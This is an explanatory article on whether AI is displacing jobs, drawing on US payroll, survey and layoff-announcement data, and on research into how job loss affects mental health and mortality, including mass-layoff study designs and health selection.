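# The mental health consequences of AI-driven job displacement, and how policy can anticipate them

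## What is the concern, and how many jobs has AI displaced so far?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good part of the desk work that companies pay people for, such as writing software, answering customers and drafting reports. The worry is that employers will use it to abolish jobs faster than the people who hold them can find new ones, and that some of those people will become ill or die sooner as a result. A large, long-standing body of research shows that people who lose a job through no fault of their own have more depression, more suicides and higher death rates afterwards than similar people who keep theirs. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference the job loss itself causes, and the great majority of people who lose a job do not die early. The forecast that AI could cause mass job loss is newer and much less certain. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,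 has warned that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites his prediction and finds little sign of it in the data. As of December 2026, AI has not produced mass unemployment in the United States or anywhere else.

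### Terms, and the size of a risk

Displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the employer closes, shrinks or abolishes the post, not because of anything the worker did. If an insurer abolishes 300 claims-handling posts and sacks five other people for misconduct, it has displaced 300 people. AI displacement is displacement in which the employer's use of AI is a main reason for abolishing the post. Jobs that an employer never offers count as a hiring shortfall, not as displacement. A firm that cuts its yearly graduate intake from 50 to 30 has displaced nobody, but 20 graduates a year will have to start work elsewhere.

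Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and have recently looked. The unemployment rate is their share of the labour force, which is everyone who is working or looking. If 96 people are working and 4 are looking, the rate is 4%. If one of the four stops looking, the rate drops to about 3%, although nobody has found a job.

AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or is already doing. In the simplest version, an occupation scores 0.6 if AI can do 12 of its 20 tasks. Exposure does not measure job loss, because an exposed occupation may shrink, or it may grow if each worker gets more done and customers buy more of the result.

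A hazard ratio for death is the death rate of one group divided by that of a comparison group. If 100 of every 10,000 workers who kept their jobs die in a year, and 117 of every 10,000 displaced workers do, the hazard ratio is 1.17, meaning the displaced workers' death rate is 17% higher. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected without the job loss. In this example there are 17 for every 10,000 displaced workers, provided the two groups were alike beforehand. Deaths of despair are deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcohol-related disease combined.

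The number of deaths linked to job loss depends on the usual death rate as well as the relative increase. If, in round numbers, 15 in every 100,000 workers die by suicide each year and the rate is twice that among displaced workers, then 30 of every 100,000 displaced workers would die by suicide and 99,970 would not. That is 15 additional deaths, or about one for every 6,700 displaced workers. Job loss alone would not explain any of these deaths, since a suicide practically never has a single cause. A 17% rise in deaths from all causes would add 68 deaths per 100,000 people if 400 would otherwise have died, over four times as many as the doubled suicide rate adds. The same increase, a hazard ratio of 1.17, would add 17 deaths a year per 100,000 young adults if their usual rate is 100, and 136 per 100,000 people in their late fifties if theirs is 800. So any estimate of deaths from AI displacement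 depends heavily on who loses their jobs as well as how many people do.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The closest look at how American jobs have changed since AI tools spread comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026, revised in August), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, leaving between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and gave each occupation an exposure score from earlier research that rated how far large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could take over its tasks. They then sorted the occupations into five bands by exposure and tracked headcount by age in each band from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

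Between then and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed band. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement across the economy.

Among 22-to-25-year-olds, however, the number working in the two most exposed bands has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while the number in the three least exposed bands has grown by about 10%. If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with their less-exposed peers, there would now be 110 of them for every 100 in November 2022. There are 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier, in July 2025. Nearly half of the current shortfall is growth that exposed occupations missed, and the rest is a decline in headcount, which can happen without layoffs, so 19% is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of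 people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed bands grew by about 10%.

Headcount can shrink because more workers leave or because fewer are hired, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. If AI were displacing them, departures from highly exposed occupations should have become more common. The gap between these occupations opened in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research on California by Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates. The main sample excludes firms that close, along with the workers they displace, but this is less worrying because the divergence persists when the researchers let firms enter and leave.

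Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused this gap. The result hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation is that the gap halves, to 9 points, when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate employment. Or the adjustment may remove the effect they are trying to measure, since AI is strongest at the written, teachable knowledge that new graduates offer, so one would expect it to affect graduate occupations. Nobody can tell which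 explanation is right from the present data.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving differently before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the drop in hiring for exposed occupations to the months after the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022. Hardly any firms were replacing junior workers with AI that year. However, the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks outright rather than to get help with them. SIEPR also notes that with further controls, the decline only becomes notable in 2024, when AI was far more capable. It seems well established that young people are getting into exposed occupations less often. AI is plausibly part of the reason,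 but how much of the decline it explains is unknown.

### What other measurements add

SIEPR compared unemployment rates using the government's monthly household survey. Since 2022, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. If AI were displacing large numbers of people, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed occupations. SIEPR cites two earlier studies for the same conclusion, including Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but the government's survey data also support that conclusion.

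The comparison can miss people who never get hired in an occupation, because the survey records an unemployed person's occupation as the last job they held. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer. If the graduate last worked in a café, the survey records that occupation instead, and the unemployment rate for programmers does not change. Unemployment by occupation therefore measures displacement reasonably well but hiring shortfalls poorly, so the SIEPR and ADP figures can both be right.

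Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, avoided the problem by looking at flows of people. They used the same household survey, split occupations into three bands of exposure, and compared workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. Young workers in the most exposed band were no more likely than before to move from a job into unemployment. But the chance that a young person just entering the labour force would find work in an exposed occupation within the first month had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. The payroll study found the same mechanism using different data and a different method. The Dallas analysis runs only to September 2025, however, and Atkinson and Yamco also warn that education could explain the pattern. They estimate that the decline would have added at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, if all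 of it had turned into unemployment. That is about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million.

The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR. But most employers report no effect of AI on their staffing. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect on employment, with gains and losses equally common, and 80% of executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

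Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and mixed. SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their firms and found that tasks had changed but employment, hours and earnings had not. SIEPR also cites British research that found the same fall in hiring of young people as in the United States.

Customer service follows the same pattern as the rest of the payroll data, though one might expect worse losses there because chatbots do much of the same work. According to SIEPR, which draws on the ADP records, the number of early-career customer service representatives in the United States has fallen notably since 2022, while the number of older ones has held fairly steady or grown.

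### What employers announce, and why they say they do it

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. It fell by a tenth of a point that month, even though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate is therefore a weak guide to whether young people are giving up looking for work.

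Much more alarming numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help departing staff find new work. Each month it tallies the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. The firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of them, or about 21%, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 announced cuts to AI since 2023. These are large numbers, but this year's AI-attributed cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand workers in the labour force.

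The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, according to CME Group's (2026) summary of that month's report, but 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together account for about two fifths of the year's total. This pattern fits a few large corporate announcements much better than a steady replacement of people by software.

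Announced job cuts are plans, and may not all lead to layoffs. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. Some of those jobs will disappear when people retire or resign, some workers may take a buyout or move to another role, and the company may change its mind. CME Group cautions that the Challenger count does not separate cuts due soon from those due later. New claims for unemployment benefits track job losses more closely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) points out that these claims stood at 181,000, the lowest since 1969, in the same week that Challenger reported a 71% monthly jump in announced cuts. The Challenger count also misses most layoffs. American employers lay off or discharge more than a million people in an ordinary month, nearly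 all without a press release, and the 75,321 cuts announced in November are a small and unrepresentative share of that.

Firms have motives to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Telling investors that software now does the work sounds better than admitting to having hired too many people in the pandemic. SIEPR suspects that some of the layoffs companies blame on AI were made to correct that overhiring or to free up cash for AI spending. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has complained of companies "AI-washing" their layoffs. When a company cuts jobs to fund AI spending, people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. Whether that counts as AI displacement depends on how one reads "the employer's use of AI".

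But firms also have motives to keep quiet. Saying that AI has replaced colleagues frightens the staff who remain and invites questions from unions and politicians. Often there is no layoff to announce, and human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and in hiring that doesn't happen, as SIEPR reports. A translation agency that closes because its customers now use a chatbot will probably blame market conditions, since it never adopted AI itself. Market and economic conditions were the reason employers gave most often in November, for 25,107 cuts.

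Employer surveys cannot establish whether a lost job would still exist without AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not is also unreliable, because the two groups differ in other ways. One study that SIEPR cites found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI products for business use. AI may have helped them grow, but it is at least as likely that firms that were already growing had the money to buy it.

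No one has measured how many jobs AI has displaced. A cautious reading of the evidence is that AI has been a main reason for the loss of between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand American jobs since 2023, and that a hiring shortfall of perhaps similar size has affected people in their early twenties. Both ranges are rough. A larger number, spread thinly over small firms that announce nothing, would be hard to detect, and would show up in the national unemployment rate only if it were very much larger.

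### Laid off, or never hired

Whether AI is causing layoffs or reducing hiring matters a great deal for health, because nearly all the health evidence concerns layoffs. The best studies follow experienced workers, often with years at one employer, through a plant closure or mass layoff and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. The AI effect measured so far falls on 22-to-25-year-olds who were not hired. They have not lost a wage that was paying a mortgage, or colleagues they had worked with for ten years. Their annual risk of death is low, so even a sizeable hazard ratio would add few deaths. But in the United States, people without a record of earnings usually cannot claim unemployment insurance (the public benefit that replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time), and a late start can hold back pay for years. Failing to find a first job may well harm mental health,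 but that is studied in a separate body of research, and a hazard ratio from laid-off factory workers in their forties cannot simply be applied to young people who were never hired.

The research on layoffs would apply much more directly if AI began to displace experienced workers in large numbers. November's announcements may be an early sign of how that could start. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and one of them, Allstate, cited AI as a factor. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said that technology firms are no longer the only companies citing AI. It will take a few years of payroll records and benefit claims to show whether these plans lead to layoffs and which workers lose their jobs.

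## Does job loss make people ill, or do ill people lose their jobs?

Unemployed people have worse health and higher death rates than employed people, partly because illness leads some people to lose their jobs. Someone with a bad back misses shifts, someone who drinks heavily makes mistakes, and an employer who has to cut staff may dismiss them first. Because of this effect, called health selection, unemployed people would be sicker on average even if losing a job did no harm.

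In a hypothetical town of 100,000 workers, 10,000 are in poor health and have a 1% chance of dying in the next year, while the other 90,000 have a 0.2% chance. Losing a job there has no effect on anyone's health, but 10% of the unhealthy workers lose theirs, against 2% of the healthy ones. This leaves 1,000 unhealthy and 1,800 healthy people unemployed. About 14 of these 2,800 die within the year, a rate of 486 per 100,000, compared with 274 among people still in work. The hazard ratio is 1.77 even though unemployment caused none of the deaths.

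Surveys that follow the same people over time suggest that selection of this kind is common. *Unemployment and self-assessed health*, which uses Finnish data from 1996 to 2001, found that people who became unemployed already rated their health lower than people who stayed in work, and that becoming unemployed did not in itself affect their ratings. Harm was somewhat easier to detect among the long-term unemployed. In *Current Unemployment, Unemployment History, and Mental Health*, Junna, Moustgaard and Martikainen (2022) compared Finns with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of fixed personal characteristics. This reduced the link between unemployment and poor mental health by about 70%, leaving a rise of half a percentage point in the probability of poor mental health while a person was unemployed.

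Comparing a person's health before and after job loss cannot rule out that a new illness led to it. If a man becomes depressed in March and loses his job in June, comparing his health in February and July can make it look as if losing the job caused his depression. To separate cause from effect, researchers need to study job losses that happened for reasons unrelated to the worker's health.

### The mass-layoff design

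When a whole plant closes, everybody loses their job, healthy or ill. If one in ten workers at a plant in the imaginary town were unhealthy, one in ten of those who lost their jobs when it closed would be too, and their hazard ratio would be 1. Economists first used plant closures to measure lost earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) applied the same idea to deaths by linking the pay records of Pennsylvania workers to Social Security death records.

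Researchers start by choosing people with stable jobs, because people who often change jobs may leave for many reasons. Sullivan and von Wachter studied men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used Danish registers to study men aged 20 to 60 who worked full time, had been in their job for at least a year, and had not been unemployed three or four years earlier.

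The next step is to find the closures or large layoffs. Sullivan and von Wachter counted a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its peak. Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, used a 50% threshold for Finland. A plant that changes owner or moves can disappear from the records while its staff carry on working, so they ignored a closure if 70% of the workers were working at another plant of the same firm within a year.

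Researchers then compare displaced workers with similar workers who stayed. Some pair individuals, but Browning and Heinesen used their whole comparison group and gave more weight to the men who most resembled the displaced. They estimated each man's chance of displacement, p, from his age, schooling, pay, industry, plant size and hospital record, and weighted each comparison worker by p/(1 − p). A man with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25, and a man with a 5% chance gets about 0.05. Their sample had 33,070 displaced men and 629,902 comparison observations.

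Before following displaced and non-displaced workers over time, researchers check that the two groups were alike. In the Danish data, 1.56% of each group had been in hospital with circulatory disease three to five years before the base year. The groups also had similar rates of hospital admission after a suicide attempt, which the weighting did not include, at 0.09% of the displaced men and 0.08% of the others.

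For outcomes that can be measured every year, such as pay or hospital stays, researchers can compare the whole path before and after the layoff. They usually do it with an event-study equation:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the outcome for worker i in year t, such as whether the worker went into hospital. The term αᵢ is that worker's usual level of the outcome, and λₜ is the effect of anything that affects everyone in that year, such as a flu epidemic. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if year t is k years after worker i's displacement and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for the comparison group. The symbol Σₖ means the sum over all values of k, including negative ones for the years before the layoff. The term εᵢₜ is what the equation leaves unexplained.

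The numbers of interest are the δₖ, each of which is the gap between the two groups k years after the layoff minus the gap in a reference year, usually the year before the layoff. Suppose 4% of the displaced workers and 3% of the others were hospitalised in the year before a closure, and 7% and 4% two years after it. The gap grew from 1 percentage point to 3, so δ₂ is 2 percentage points. If the δₖ for the years before the closure are close to zero, the two groups were already moving together, which makes it more believable that they would have continued to do so without the closure.

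This equation cannot be used to study deaths, because everyone in the study is alive on the day of the layoff, so there is no earlier trend to compare and no usual level αᵢ to subtract. Researchers who study mortality replace αᵢ with characteristics measured before the layoff, such as age, pay and past hospital stays. They must then assume that, among workers alike in these respects, chance determined who worked at a plant that closed.

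### How it can go wrong

An employer who dismisses a third of the staff still chooses whom to dismiss, and may choose the sick. One remedy is to study only full closures. Sullivan and von Wachter instead compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, so it didn't matter whom the employer picked. The results agreed with those for the displaced men alone, which is good evidence that selective dismissal did not produce the results for displaced men.

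Even when a plant closes completely, some people leave before the end. If the healthiest find other jobs first, those who remain on the last day will be sicker than the original workforce. Browning and Heinesen dealt with this by dating each closure to the year in which the plant shed the most workers, which may be before it shut. They then counted everyone who had been on the payroll the November before. About 85% of the displaced men in their study left in that year.

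Job cuts may also affect the comparison workers. If their own employer is cutting jobs, they may be worried or overworked, which would make the displaced look less harmed than they are. Browning and Heinesen left out comparison workers whose plants were downsizing or would close within five years. *The effects of workplace downsizing on cause-specific mortality*, a Finnish study by Martikainen, Mäki and Jäntti, is somewhat reassuring, as it found no excess deaths among people who stayed on at workplaces that had shrunk. Harm to comparison workers could be a bigger problem for studies of AI displacement, because workers at other firms may fear that the same software will replace them.

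Deaths are also rare among people of working age, especially from any one cause. In the first year, 15 of the 33,070 displaced Danish men died by suicide, against about 4 expected from the comparison group's rate. The hazard ratio was 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 11.4. The data suggest that suicides rose, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. By 20 years, the number of suicides had reached 79 and the hazard ratio had fallen to 1.13, with an interval that includes 1, meaning no difference.

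### Did the firms that closed have sicker workers?

Even a study of full closures will overstate the harm of job loss if the firms that close already had less healthy workers. This could happen because struggling firms may pay badly or have dangerous work. *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2015) tested this by using Dutch records to calculate how many of each firm's workers had died in the previous four years.

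The study covered men aged 45 to 59 who had been with the same firm for at least five years, earned at least €20,000 a year and worked at firms with 5 to 399 staff. In 8,394 cases the firm closed between 2003 and 2005, and in 840,915 the man stayed in his job. To limit the problem of people leaving early, the study excluded firms that had shrunk by 20% or more in the four years before. It also excluded closures after which at least 40% of the staff went to one new employer, since these were probably takeovers.

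The firms that closed did have sicker workers. In the four years before anybody in the study lost a job, 1.05% of their workers died, on average, compared with 0.88% at the firms that stayed open. Their death rate was therefore already about a fifth higher.

Bloemen and colleagues then estimated that a closure adds 0.60 percentage points to a man's chance of dying within five years. They controlled for his age, pay, family, industry, recent hospital stays and other characteristics, and for similar information about his firm's workforce, including its past death rate. About 18 of every 1,000 men who stayed in their jobs died within five years, so the estimate implies about 24 deaths per 1,000 displaced men.

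The table shows Bloemen and colleagues' main result and their estimates with different controls or samples. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Version of the estimate | Added chance of death within five years (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| Without the firm's past death rate | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.13 |
| Without any information about the firm's workforce | 0.83 | 0.48 to 1.18 |
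| Including firms that had already been shrinking or growing | 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.66 |
| Including men with one to four years in the job | 0.15 | −0.11 to 0.41 |
| Bankruptcies only | 0.11 | −0.65 to 0.87 |

Without controls for the firm, the estimate is 0.83 points, so more than a quarter of the apparent effect came from differences between the firms. Controlling for the past death rate accounts for most of the reduction. Earlier studies of closures did not have this control, so their estimates are probably somewhat too high.

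The figure of 0.60 may not be exactly right either. Most of these firms were small, and one death in four years at a firm of 20 people is mostly chance, so the past death rate is a crude measure of the workforce's health. Controlling for it probably doesn't remove all of the selection. But if the stress of working for a failing firm kills some people, the control also removes deaths that should count as harm from the closure.

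The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Workers have the least control over closures caused by bankruptcy, and in the Netherlands these usually left them without severance pay, so one would expect at least as large an effect. But only 1,552 men lost their jobs this way, and the interval is wide enough to include both zero and 0.60.

The result for men with shorter tenure is harder to dismiss. They make up only about an eighth of the enlarged sample, yet including them reduces the estimate by three quarters. Taken literally, this means that closures made them less likely to die. Bloemen and colleagues suggest that these men are more flexible and cope better, which could explain an effect of zero but hardly a protective one. The size of the effect seems to depend on exactly which men are in the sample, and the confidence interval around 0.60 does not reflect this dependence.

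### The Finnish case for selection

Much of the doubt about whether job loss kills comes from Finland, where unemployment rose to over 20% in the early 1990s. Martikainen, Mäki and Jäntti (2007) compared unemployed with employed people in 1989, before the slump, and in 1994. According to the summary in *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises*, the unemployed were more likely to die in both periods, but the difference was smaller in 1994. People whose workplace had closed or shrunk substantially had lower mortality than people from workplaces of stable size.

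Researchers usually read this as evidence for selection, and the imaginary town shows why. If a slump leads employers there to dismiss 30% of the unhealthy workers and 22% of the healthy ones, the death rate among the unemployed falls from 486 to 305 per 100,000 and the hazard ratio from 1.77 to 1.12. Nobody's risk of dying has changed, but a larger share of the unemployed are now healthy. Heggebø and Dahl (2015), in *Unemployment and health selection in diverging economic conditions*, found this pattern in surveys from 28 European countries. Between 2007 and 2011 the unemployed became a healthier group, but only in the six countries where unemployment had at least doubled to more than 10%, such as Spain and Ireland.

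The Finnish result shows that a simple comparison of unemployed and employed people exaggerates the harm, but it is weaker evidence that unemployment does no harm. The gap in death rates narrowed in the slump but did not close, and it might have narrowed partly because unemployment is easier to bear when many neighbours are out of work too.

The comparison also groups people by whether they are employed, not by whether they were displaced. A displaced worker who soon finds another job counts as employed. Those who stay unemployed include people whom employers turned down because of their health, so selection happens again at hiring. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the effects of displacement, whatever its result.

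Sullivan and von Wachter cite the Finnish study as finding no effect. They note that European workers often have universal health insurance and usually lose less pay than Americans when they lose a job. The true effect may therefore be smaller in Finland than in Pennsylvania.

Later Finnish research has moved towards a middle position. In *The Association Between Unemployment and Mortality*, Junna, Moustgaard, Martikainen and colleagues (2020) followed 275,738 Finns and compared people who became unemployed from stable, shrinking and closed workplaces with people who did not. They concluded that selection explains part of the excess deaths among the unemployed, but that unemployment may cause some of the deaths linked to alcohol and drugs.

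Zellers and colleagues studied everyone displaced in the same slump, whether or not they found new work. They compared 114,257 people who lost jobs in closures or mass layoffs with 476,566 who did not. The displaced had a 9% higher death rate up to 2020. The Dutch result suggests that this figure is too high, because Zellers and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, marital status, education and whether people had children under 18, and not for earlier health or the firm's past death rate.

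They also looked at causes of death that job loss should not affect, to test for hidden differences between the groups. They found no clear difference in deaths from dementia and hormonal diseases, but deaths from infectious and respiratory disease were more common among the displaced in the longer follow-ups. Smoking after a layoff might explain the respiratory deaths, or the displaced may have been less healthy to begin with.

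Selection probably explains much of the gap in mental health between unemployed and employed people, and a smaller part of the gap between displaced workers and those who stayed. Even after correcting for selection, job loss probably does some harm to long-serving workers, though less than the raw figures suggest.

### Whose job losses the results describe

At its best, the design measures the average effect of a closure on one kind of worker. That effect includes everything that follows from the closure, such as lower pay, a worse job or, in the United States, the loss of health insurance, and the design alone cannot show which of these caused the harm. The workers are mostly men who had held steady jobs for years. Bloemen and colleagues left women out because too few met their criteria, partly because many Dutch women worked part-time. The men in their study could claim 70% of their final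 wage for up to five years, depending on how long they had worked, so the 0.60 points may be too low for people with little or no benefit. Sullivan and von Wachter warn that their results may overstate the harm to a typical displaced worker because Pennsylvania's recession in the early 1980s was so severe.

AI displacement, unlike a plant closure, will often be selective. An insurer that automates half the work of its claims department decides which half of the staff to keep. Comparing the people it dismisses with the people it keeps would reintroduce health selection, and would probably make AI look more harmful than it is. The firm-level comparison that Sullivan and von Wachter used would still work if researchers can tell which firms cut jobs because of AI. Researchers would need to follow everyone on the payroll before the cuts, including those who kept their jobs, and compare them with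 the staff of similar insurers that did not automate.

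## How does losing a job harm mental health?

Unemployed people are about twice as likely as employed people to have psychological problems. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared the two groups at a single point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16% of employed people. The overall gap in distress was 0.51 standard deviations, which means the average unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of employed people.

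Some of this gap exists because people with poor mental health are more likely to be unemployed in the first place, which most of the studies couldn't rule out because they compared different people at a single moment. Paul and Moser found that people with poor mental health lose jobs more often and take longer to find new ones, but judged these effects to be weak. The newest meta-analysis, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), used only studies that followed people over time, 38 in all, and found a much smaller gap of 0.19. If 16% of people in work have psychological problems, that gap implies about 21% among the unemployed. The difference is five percentage points, compared with 18 in Paul and Moser's raw percentages.

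Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low, and results vary across the 38 studies far more than chance would explain. The margin of error on their estimate runs from about two to about eight more people in every 100. Picchio (2023), in *Unemployment and health*, also found that unemployment affects mental health more than physical health, and that the effect is smaller in studies designed to isolate causal effects. The true average effect is probably much closer to 0.19 than to 0.51.

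A small average change in questionnaire scores can hide serious illness. The same average could result from everyone feeling slightly worse, or from most people feeling slightly worse for a while and a few developing depression that needs treatment.

### Evidence from treatment records

Kuhn, Lalive and Zweimüller found that job loss in Austria raised spending on antidepressants and on hospital treatment for mental illness, as reported in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality* (Hill, Regmi and Swensen, 2026). Medical records miss people who never seek help, but a prescription or a hospital stay means that a doctor thought someone needed care.

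Taiwan's records are unusually complete because one national insurer covers everybody, and workers stay in the data when they lose their jobs. *Long-term Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings and Mental Health* (Tsai, Huang and Yang, 2024) examines 29,543 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2005 and 2007 and 9,700 who lost theirs in plant closures. All had been employed for at least five years. The paper compares them with 332,720 workers at stable firms, weighted to resemble the displaced.

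Ten years later, the displaced workers had made about half a visit more per person to a doctor for mental illness than the 3.3 they would otherwise have made. This was a rise of 15% after mass layoffs and 16% after plant closures. Nearly all the additional visits were for mood, anxiety and stress-related disorders. Treatment costs rose by 62% after mass layoffs, but from such a low base that the increase was only about 2,400 Taiwan dollars (less than 100 US dollars) over the whole period. The effect was larger among men and among older and lower-paid workers.

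The 15% is probably somewhat too high, because Tsai and colleagues limited the comparison group to people with earnings in every month of the study. Anyone who became too depressed to work therefore dropped out of the comparison group but stayed in the displaced group. On the other hand, the figures leave out displaced workers who were ill but saw no doctor.

Researchers found no increase in mental health treatment after a much more complete shutdown in Australia. Ford, General Motors and Toyota all stopped making cars there in 2016 and 2017, and about 14,000 people lost their jobs at the carmakers and their suppliers. *Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, de New and Johnston, 2025) compared 4,115 blue-collar car workers with 4,115 people in the same occupations in other manufacturing industries or in construction. Among older, lower-skilled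 car workers, salary income fell by 44% and employment by 11 percentage points, but car workers did not use more mental healthcare than the comparison group. An earlier version of the study, *Impacts on Workers from the Shutdown of a National Automotive Manufacturing Industry* (Abayasekara, Johnston and de New), reports that lower-skilled car workers took fewer antidepressants, sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs.

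Abayasekara and colleagues think the support given to workers may explain this. Workers had around three years' notice, redundancy payments of roughly 80,000 to 117,000 Australian dollars, and free counselling, which is missing from the health records because it was provided outside the public system. Losing a job along with everyone else in the industry may also carry less stigma. Lack of money for treatment is a less likely explanation, because prescriptions are cheap in Australia and use of prescribed drugs also fell among workers who had seen a family doctor.

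These explanations are plausible, but nobody can test them properly because no Australian car plant closed without the support. The study also includes everyone who worked in the industry near the plants in 2011, and a few of them may have kept their jobs. That could hide a small rise in treatment, but is unlikely to hide a large one.

### Partners

Job loss may also harm the people who live with the worker. Picchio reports that Marcus, in a study of couples in Germany, found that the partner's mental health suffers almost as much as the worker's own. If this is right, studies that count only displaced workers miss a good part of the harm.

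Expecting a job loss seems to affect workers' partners less than the workers themselves. *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* (Miele, 2024) found in British data that workers became more distressed once they expected their job to end, but their partners did not.

### Before the layoff and after the next job

The most detailed timeline comes from *Job Loss and Mental Health* (Bargain, Hérault and Nettle, 2026), which used 22 years of an Australian household survey that includes 4,251 redundancies. It compared each person's mental health with their own at other times. The survey scores mental health from 0 to 100, and the average is about 75. A year before a redundancy, people were already 0.8 points below their usual level. The gap was 2.1 points in the last quarter before the job ended and 2.0 points in the first quarter afterwards.

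People who found a new job were back at their usual level by the third quarter after the redundancy. People still without work were about 3 points down after a year and showed no lasting improvement. Three points is roughly 0.19 standard deviations, the same as Sterud and colleagues' average.

The early decline is harder to explain. Bargain and colleagues expected a different pattern among people who saw the redundancy coming, but those who had told the survey they might lose their job fared about the same as those who had put the risk at zero. They suspect that working conditions deteriorate for everyone before a layoff, for example through frozen pay or reduced hours. Miele's British results suggest that expecting to lose a job is itself harmful. *Trajectories of Antidepressant Medication before and after the Onset of Unemployment*, a Norwegian study of prescription records, found the largest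 effect around the time when people anticipated losing their job. The decline may also be partly due to selection, if employers lay off people who are already struggling. Whichever explanation is right, a study that treats the month before the layoff as a healthy baseline will understate the harm.

Recovery among people who find work also has two possible explanations. A new job may restore their mental health, or employers may prefer to hire people who are already recovering. Bargain and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause. Sterud and colleagues, too, found that symptoms fall when people return to work, by 0.19 standard deviations in comparisons of the same people over time and by 0.27 in comparisons of changes between groups.

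Researchers disagree about whether people recover fully once they are back in work. Harm to wellbeing, health or pay that lasts after a return to work is called scarring, and older studies of life satisfaction found it fairly consistently. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, describes two later studies that used updated methods. Rauf (2021) used American data and challenged the existence of scarring. Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring (2023) applied the same methods to German data and found that people were still less satisfied with their lives at least five years after returning to work.

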